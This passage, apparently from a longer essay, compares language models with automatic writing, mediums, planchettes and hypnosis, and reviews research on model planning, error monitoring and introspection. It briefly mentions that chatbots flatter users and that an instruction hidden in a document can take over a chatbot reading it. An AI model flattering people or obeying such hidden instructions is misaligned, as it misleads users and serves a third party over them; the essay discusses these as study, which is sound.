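A language model uses the text so far to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a limit. The scores depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, engineers have the model predict the next token, over and over, in an enormous collection of human writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the correct tokens would have scored higher. Companies usually then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which helps turn a program that continues any text into a chatbot that answers questions.

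A setting called the temperature controls how much chance matters. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that after "My favorite animal is a" the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "dragon" 0.2. At a temperature of 1 these stay the same. At 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. Near zero, the program always takes the most likely token. Language Hat's blog post *Babel* quotes a 2021 essay by the American writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, which gives "Wibblezoo" as an example of what GPT-3 might name as its favourite animal at a high temperature. She wrote that with the temperature at zero and no prompt, GPT-3's output became absurdly repetitive.

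### Yeats's wife, a hypnotist and the Surrealists

In *The automatic muse*, published on Rough Type, the American writer Nicholas Carr compared GPT-3 with Georgie Hyde-Lees, the wife of the Irish poet W. B. Yeats. He thought GPT-3 resembled a medium because it rearranges the words of the past. Hyde-Lees began writing down messages that she credited to spirits four days after the couple married in October 1917, and they held more than 400 sessions. When Yeats offered to spend the rest of his life interpreting the messages, the spirits replied that they had come "to give you metaphors for poetry". Carr also admired "Ghosts", a story by Vauhini Vara, who had been unable to write about her sister's death until she began giving GPT-3 sentences about it to continue. One continuation included the line "It felt like my life was an accident", in which Carr heard the pain of other bereaved people.

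The spiritualists' claim that the words come from the dead is in one respect truer of GPT-3 than of Hyde-Lees, since many of the people whose writing trained it must have died. But a medium claims to pass on what a particular dead person wants to say, and GPT-3 does not pass on anyone's message. Hyde-Lees also knew her husband and his interests, so she could write scripts to suit him whether or not she realised it. GPT-3's only information about Vara was the sentences she typed. The line about the accident probably seems to be about her mainly because she could recognise her own grief in it.

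Tenille McDermott discussed Yeats and Hyde-Lees in *Ghostwriting in the machine*, a Griffith Review essay on chatbots. She quotes the novelist and spiritualist Arthur Conan Doyle, who warned that automatic writing "lends itself very readily to self-deception" and compared the medium to stained glass that tints the light. McDermott thinks that the couple got their own occult beliefs back from the spirits, and that chatbots likewise return their users' beliefs because companies design them to please. Chatbots do often flatter, and a user who wants reassurance may get little else. But not all of their output is "ourselves, refracted", as she concludes. If a chatbot correctly translates a letter from a language the user can't read, the translation can't have come from the user, by the same logic as a message-passing test. Someone who talks to a chatbot about her own theories is in much the same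 position as Yeats because she has no such check.

O'Gieblyn told Nautilus that she had writer's block during the pandemic, and that GPT-3's wild and poetic output made her curious about "what it means to produce language without consciousness". She went to a hypnotist and filled notebooks with automatic writing, including a passage about "Dawn bells and doorbells and daffodils". In her essay she wondered how much of her ordinary writing was "essentially autocomplete".

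When she reread the hypnosis texts, she found that she had copied some phrases from other writers. One came from Nabokov's *Lolita*, and another inverted an image of Ezra Pound's. According to the extracts on Language Hat, she called this cryptomnesia, Flournoy's word for Hélène Smith's forgotten reading, and thought it was endemic to language models too. She cited a 2019 study in which about 1 per cent of the output of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, repeated its training text word for word. She also described a GPT-3 poem whose last stanza was Byron's.

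Copied text is easier to trace to its source in a model than in a medium. Flournoy could never show when Smith had seen the book about Prince Sivrouka, whereas anyone who has a model's training text can search it. But O'Gieblyn had mistaken a memory for a new idea, and a stanza copied by a model is evidence of copying, not of that kind of mistake.

O'Gieblyn also wrote that brain scans had confirmed that the words in automatic writing are not the writer's own, because the frontal lobe "goes black". The scans of Brazilian mediums did not show so dramatic a change, and no scan could show whose words they were.

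Montfort (2024), a poet who works with computers, sees the absence of a writer as an attraction. In *Automatism for Digital Text Surrealists*, he claims that "Automatism can be done without a mind, just with texts". Breton and Soupault wrote fast to reach their own unconscious minds. Montfort wants to reach what lies beneath all the writing a model learned from, which he calls the "id of the internet". In his version of Freud, training on people's ratings gives a chatbot a superego that restrains the id, so he prefers models without this training. He ran one, GPT-NeoX, on his own laptop at a temperature of 0.7, gave it the words "My biggest fear is that", and waited more than an hour for a short poem. In the poem, somebody in the street asks another person whether they are a dog, and the other person says no.

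The Surrealists are a better precedent here than the mediums, because they gave up control of the words but still published them under their own names. Montfort likewise offers the poem as "my own", in quotation marks. The Freudian part is harder to accept, because an id holds a person's unadmitted wishes, whereas a collection of books and web pages holds what people were willing to write down. Montfort also chose the opening words, the temperature and which poem to print, so even a raw model didn't give him unfiltered access to the collection.

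### A planchette with many hands

In the newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell compared a language model with the planchette itself. A planchette is uncanny because it seems to have a life of its own, although its movement is a side effect of several people's finger movements. Farrell thinks a model is similar because it turns the words of an enormous number of people into texts that are "not the intended creation of any conscious mind". These texts seem to carry a message, but its source is unclear. He calls them eerie in the sense of the critic Mark Fisher, who used the word for situations in which we can't tell what kind of agent is acting, or whether there is one.

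The blindfolded students in the experiment moved a planchette alone without knowing it, which suggests that Farrell was wrong to write that a planchette doesn't work if only one person touches it.

His comparison describes the source of the content well. Nobody who contributed to the training text chose the dog in Montfort's poem, just as neither player need have had HENRY in mind when the planchette began to move. But Ouija players push at the same moment, hear the question and can take their fingers away. The people whose writing trained a model wrote it years ago, mostly without knowing that it would be used this way, and they can't withdraw its influence. The engineers who selected the text, the raters who marked the answers and the user who typed the prompt can each affect a particular answer far more than a single novelist or blogger in the training text can, and they know that they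 are influencing the program.

If a company's chatbot gives a customer wrong advice, the company should answer for it, because it put the chatbot on its website and could have tested it or taken it down. Picturing the model as a planchette under millions of fingers obscures this by making the model look like an "accountability sink". Farrell mentions this term, which is Dan Davies's, for an arrangement that lets people make things happen without anyone attributing the results to them.

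### The hypnotised subject

Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025), in *Automatic minds*, compared language models with people under hypnosis and found the same features in both. Responses are automatic, coming from learned associations without deliberation. Monitoring is weak, so a hypnotised person may confidently remember something that never happened, and a model may state an invented fact as confidently as a true one. The immediate context also outweighs stable knowledge. A suggestion can override what a hypnotised person knows, much as an instruction hidden in a document can take over a chatbot that reads it.

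Riva and colleagues explain these features with Donald Norman and Tim Shallice's theory, in which a routine process selects among competing habits and a supervisory system steps in when the situation is new or complicated. They think that hypnosis impairs the supervisory system, while a language model never had one and relies on the user's prompt instead. They conclude that both have "functional agency", the capacity for complex behaviour that suits a goal, without "subjective agency", the awareness of intending it.

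The output of both automatic writers and language models depends on context. Spanos got different pain ratings from the hidden observer by changing the instructions, and a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's answer.

The claim about automaticity is weaker, because it doesn't describe hypnosis well. Riva and colleagues cite a study in which hypnosis increased interference in the Stroop task, as though reading had become more automatic. But suggesting to people that the words are meaningless symbols reduces the same interference, and Hilgard's key-pressing experiment also counts against automaticity. They also cite cold control theory, in which a hypnotised person has a working supervisor but a false belief about what it is doing, so a program without a supervisor would be a very different case.

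They also write at first that models lack any equivalent of a supervisory system, but later that models have some ability to monitor themselves, though a poorly calibrated one. They are otherwise careful to limit the comparison to function, and they acknowledge that a hypnotised person still has emotions, a sense of self and a lifetime of memories. They state that a model has "no inner world" without arguing for it.

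### The four questions again

Montfort's poem begins "My biggest fear is that somebody will be walking down the street". The table applies the four questions to that sentence and to the name HENRY, which the planchette spelled after two players asked a spirit for its first name.

| Question | The sentence about the street | HENRY |
|---|---|---|
| Whose muscles moved? | The poet's, for the first five words; a laptop produced the rest | The two players' |
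| Whose knowledge fixed the words? | That of the many people whose writing trained the model, along with the poet's opening and chance | The players' knowledge of names, along with chance in the first few letters |
| Who felt like the author? | Nobody, as far as anyone can tell; the poet calls it his own in quotation marks | Probably neither player |
| Who answers for the text? | The poet, who published it | Nobody has needed to |

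The question about muscles hardly applies to a language model, which has no hand. The experiments with Chevreul's pendulum and Faraday's lever therefore don't help explain how it writes, although they are the best-established part of the explanation of the séance.

In both cases, many people's knowledge made some words likely and chance helped determine which ones appeared. Running GPT-NeoX again with different random draws might well have produced a different fear. An experimenter who wanted to know why the planchette spelled HENRY could ask the players whether they knew anyone called Henry, but nobody can ask the thousands of people whose sentences made "street" a likely word.

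The person responsible for generated text is often someone who asked for it, and that person's situation is usually the reverse of a medium's. Cummins moved the pen and said that the words were not hers, whereas *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports that people who have a program write for them declare themselves the authors but don't feel that they own the text. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a related worry that help from a model makes writing easier but can weaken the user's sense of authorship. In its experiment, people wrote an email without help, a proposal with suggested next sentences and a cover letter with advice from a persona called Emma. Because the kind of document changed along with the kind of help, either could have caused a difference in felt authorship.

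### No ordinary state to depart from

An automatic writer usually feels like the author of what she writes, but reports that some of her writing lacks this feeling. Cummins's ordinary writing was slow and took effort, so she could compare the Cleophas scripts with it. The comparator account, retrospective inference and cold control theory are all attempts to explain such exceptions.

Researchers don't know of any condition in which a model feels like the author of its sentences, so they can't describe its other writing as a departure from normal. If everything a model writes is automatic, the word doesn't distinguish any of its writing from the rest.

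A chatbot's statements about itself don't settle whether it feels like the author of its text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that models learn from texts in which people describe their own minds, so they can imitate such descriptions whether or not they have anything to describe. A model may correctly call itself a "transformer-based language model", the technical name for its design, because it learned the phrase in training, without having inspected its own workings. Companies can also train a chatbot to deny having experiences or to be open-minded about them, so two models that write in the same way could give opposite answers about whether they meant what they wrote. Nobody knows whether a model could have a sense of agency.

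Mediums also learned what to say about their writing from the people around them. But when a person says that her words came from somewhere else, others have good reason to think she had some experience, even if her beliefs influenced it, because they know what writing is like for them and she has the same sort of brain. This reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, which works differently and learned to describe experience from people's descriptions of it.

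Defenders of the comparison can reply that the human cases show skilled language doesn't need felt authorship. Arlene understood the sentences she copied while her attention was on a story, and Cummins wrote pages of connected prose that she took to be dictation. If people can write without the feeling, its absence in a model is no reason to deny that the model's sentences are real language. This seems right, and it also means that a chatbot's fluency is no reason to suppose it must contain an author who feels responsible for the words.

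The human evidence for composing without a feeling of authorship is weak. Arlene was taking dictation, Solomons and Stein mostly produced fragments, and Cummins may have forgotten composing her scripts. All of them had also spent many years learning to write while usually knowing what they were saying. Their cases suggest that people who can already compose can sometimes do so without the feeling, but can't show that anything could learn to compose without ever having it. Language models may be an example, but only if they lack the feeling, which the comparison was supposed to help establish.

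The word "automatic" makes language models and automatic writers look more alike than they are. David Eddyshaw, a reader of Language Hat, objected that an activity can be automatic, in that it needs no conscious input, without being machine-like. He wrote that his own unconscious solves cryptic crosswords that defeat him when he tries to reason them out.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model draws one token at a time, but it can represent words it may write later. Rhyming verse is a good test of this, because a writer who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a line ending in "grab it" and looked at its internal activity before it began the next line. They found representations of both "rabbit"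 and "habit". Without intervention, the model ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to "rabbit", it ended with "a powerful habit", so it had also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans if an internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an". The researchers tested models from the Qwen-3 family. The smallest always chose "a", the more common article, while the one with 14 billion parameters got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. When the researchers switched off the parts of the internal activity that represented the coming noun, the models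 chose "an" less reliably, and when they amplified those parts, models that had been failing improved. In rhyming couplets, the models often picked a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom built the line towards it.

Researchers can also mistake information that is present in a model for information that the model uses. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyming word from a model's internal activity at the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyme. The classifiers worked well in the largest models of all three families tested. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that needed a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63 per cent of the samples. That estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates ranging from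 40 to 90 per cent. The replacement had almost no effect in any other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, because those models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

The same distinction applies to the gaze study of Ouija players, which couldn't show that expecting a letter moved the planchette. Ma and Rui could replace one expectation with another and observe the effect on the text, which nobody can do with a Ouija player.

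*What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters, which is much more widespread planning than Ma and Rui or Hanna and Ameisen find. The teams used different tests, and part of the disagreement is probably about how much a representation has to do to count as a plan. By any of these definitions, some models sometimes prepare for a word they haven't yet written. Ouija players, by contrast, can drift into a word whose ending none of them foresaw.

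This evidence of planning counts against the idea that a model only ever considers the next token, but it doesn't refute the claim that models complete patterns. A program that learns to predict human writing will do better if it represents where a sentence is going, so planning a rhyme may be part of completing the pattern. Such planning is also far from deliberation, since people plan words ahead as they speak, usually without noticing. The experiments concern the choice between "a" and "an" or a line of verse, rather than an hour of prose.

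### Noticing a mistake

A model that plans its work does not necessarily monitor it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open models make 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems, stating after each step how confident they were in it and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which had agreed with a human marker on 28 of 30 solutions in a check, then located the first mistake in each failed attempt. When the models made that mistake, their average stated confidence was between 95 and 99.9 per cent. Confidence fell by ten points or more at fewer than one in ten of these mistakes. The ratings were little better than chance at distinguishing sound steps from mistaken ones.

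Theron then changed the ratings at the mistaken step and let the models continue. They recovered more often when the rating was 10 per cent than when it was 95 per cent, by between 4 and 23 percentage points depending on the model. So they could repair some mistakes that they had not flagged. Faraday's sitters also stopped pushing once a pointer showed them what their hands were doing. But the pointer moved only when somebody pushed, whereas the low rating acted more like a hypnotist's suggestion, affecting the models even when there was nothing to correct. When Theron attached it to a correct step, the models often abandoned sound reasoning, and the proportion of problems solved fell by up to 23 percentage points.

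This is the best support for the claim that Riva and colleagues make about weak monitoring, though it comes from fairly small models not specially trained to check and revise long chains of reasoning. The percentage a model states may also be a poor guide to its internal processing. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an internal signal, separate from the probability the model gave its answer, that helps the model detect errors and predicts which ones it can correct. The argument for a separate signal is that the process that picked an answer favoured it over all the others, so that process can hardly reveal that the answer is wrong.

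Models sometimes act on such an evaluation unprompted. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B so that its answers went off topic. The model sometimes broke off with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. The researchers analysed 146 of these recoveries and found that activity linked to backtracking began to rise shortly before the model started to correct itself. This sample included only successful recoveries, so it can't show how often the model failed to recover. The model had also already written the irrelevant sentences before this activity rose, so it may have been responding to the text, much as an automatic writer learns what her hand has written by reading it.

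Given these results, "without monitoring" is too strong. The models in these studies could often correct a mistake if something drew attention to it, and they had some internal information about their errors, but their stated confidence was a bad guide to either.

### Asking a model what is going on inside it

Hilgard could have tested his hidden observer better by secretly changing the water temperature. Lindsey ran a similar test on Anthropic's models. He recorded a model's internal activity while it processed a text in capital letters, subtracted its activity for a control text, and used the difference as a representation of capitals. He then told the model that he might insert a "thought" into its activity, sometimes did so, and asked whether it noticed one. When he inserted the representation of capitals, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.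 It reported the insertion before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept to it. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when he made the insertion at the right place and strength.

Lindsey sets four conditions for calling such an answer introspective. It must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have worked it out by reading its own text. It must also come from a representation of the state as a state, not just from a tendency to say the word. He admits that he hasn't shown the last condition directly. He also warns that failures outnumber successes, and that details such as the thought being "overly intense" may be embellishments that his own prompt encouraged, much as Janet's patient needed encouragement before Adrienne acquired a name.

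Lindsey also forced the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1. The model afterwards described the word as an accident, but if he had inserted a representation of bread into its earlier activity, it described the word as intended.

Others have repeated the basic result and looked for simpler explanations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts the rate of false alarms in the two Opus models at around zero and describes several later studies. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found the effect in open models, and asked whether a model might merely register that the text looks improbable, given its altered state. The model would then be reacting to an oddity without having access to a particular thought. The insertion might also simply make a model more likely to answer "yes", but a different researcher got better-than-chance results on a task that had no yes-or-no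 answer.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the insertion before asking the model about it. The written conversation was the same whether or not there had been an insertion, so better-than-chance answers had to come from something that persisted inside the model. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also kept the visible text fixed while moving the insertion from one position to another. It identified some internal components that influence whether a model reports an insertion and others that influence where it says the insertion was.

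So some of what models report about themselves depends on their internal states, and the evidence for this is better than Hilgard's evidence for the hidden observer. But it comes from artificial insertions, which no model meets in ordinary use. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5 per cent of insertions, with no false alarms. The extra training may have brought out an existing ability that ordinary training had not, or it may have taught the models a new skill, as practice taught Diane and John to write down categories while they read. Either way, a model that can report an inserted word may still be wrong about whether it meant an ordinary sentence.

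### Words that nobody meant

The Italian novelist Italo Calvino thought writers are "already writing machines" when things are going well. In *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, Mollema (2024) takes up his idea of a literature machine, which combines words until a combination unexpectedly means something to a reader. Mollema thinks chatbots are machines of this kind. They look like users of language because they take part in language-games, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for the everyday activities in which people use words. But Mollema thinks it is a mistake to credit a chatbot with love or fear, because it has no body to look after and no life to lose.

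If this is right, the reader supplies much of the meaning. HOLO's *Rob Horning on How Automatic Writing Is the Missing Link* (2022) quotes the critic Rob Horning, who describes generated prose as having a sense that a reader can "extract, or project on it". O'Gieblyn reread her hypnosis notebooks as if they were scripture, unable to tell which images mattered, until a friend texted that she could decide that for herself. She came to agree that interpretation was her responsibility. Yet she told Nautilus that meaning is "created between two minds", and her notebooks involved only one, unless her waking self counts as a second mind when it reads what she wrote under hypnosis.

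These views are easier to reconcile if we separate what words mean in a language from what somebody means by using them. The sentence "Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina" is true whether a geographer writes it, a planchette spells it or a program generates it. It gets its meaning from generations of people who have used those words in that way, so even a generated sentence depends on human speakers in general, though not on any particular one. If wind traced the words in sand, their truth would be just an accident, but a model that gets the sentence right learned from people who used those words to talk about Argentina.

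Other words depend on a particular person to mean something by them. If neither player was thinking of a Henry, the name HENRY didn't refer to anyone. Anyone can understand "My biggest fear", but the "my" in the generated poem doesn't obviously refer to anybody. A chatbot can write a message that reads like a condolence, but nobody has offered condolences until a person decides to send it.

The accusations typed through facilitated communication were easy to understand, but they were not the testimony of the person who seemed to be making them. A generated confession or consent form would raise the same problem, however well it read. Generated words can gain an author later if someone who understands them adopts them as her own. Vara did this with GPT-3's sentence about her life being an accident, which she published in a story about her sister. Her introduction to the story explained how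 she had come to use the program.
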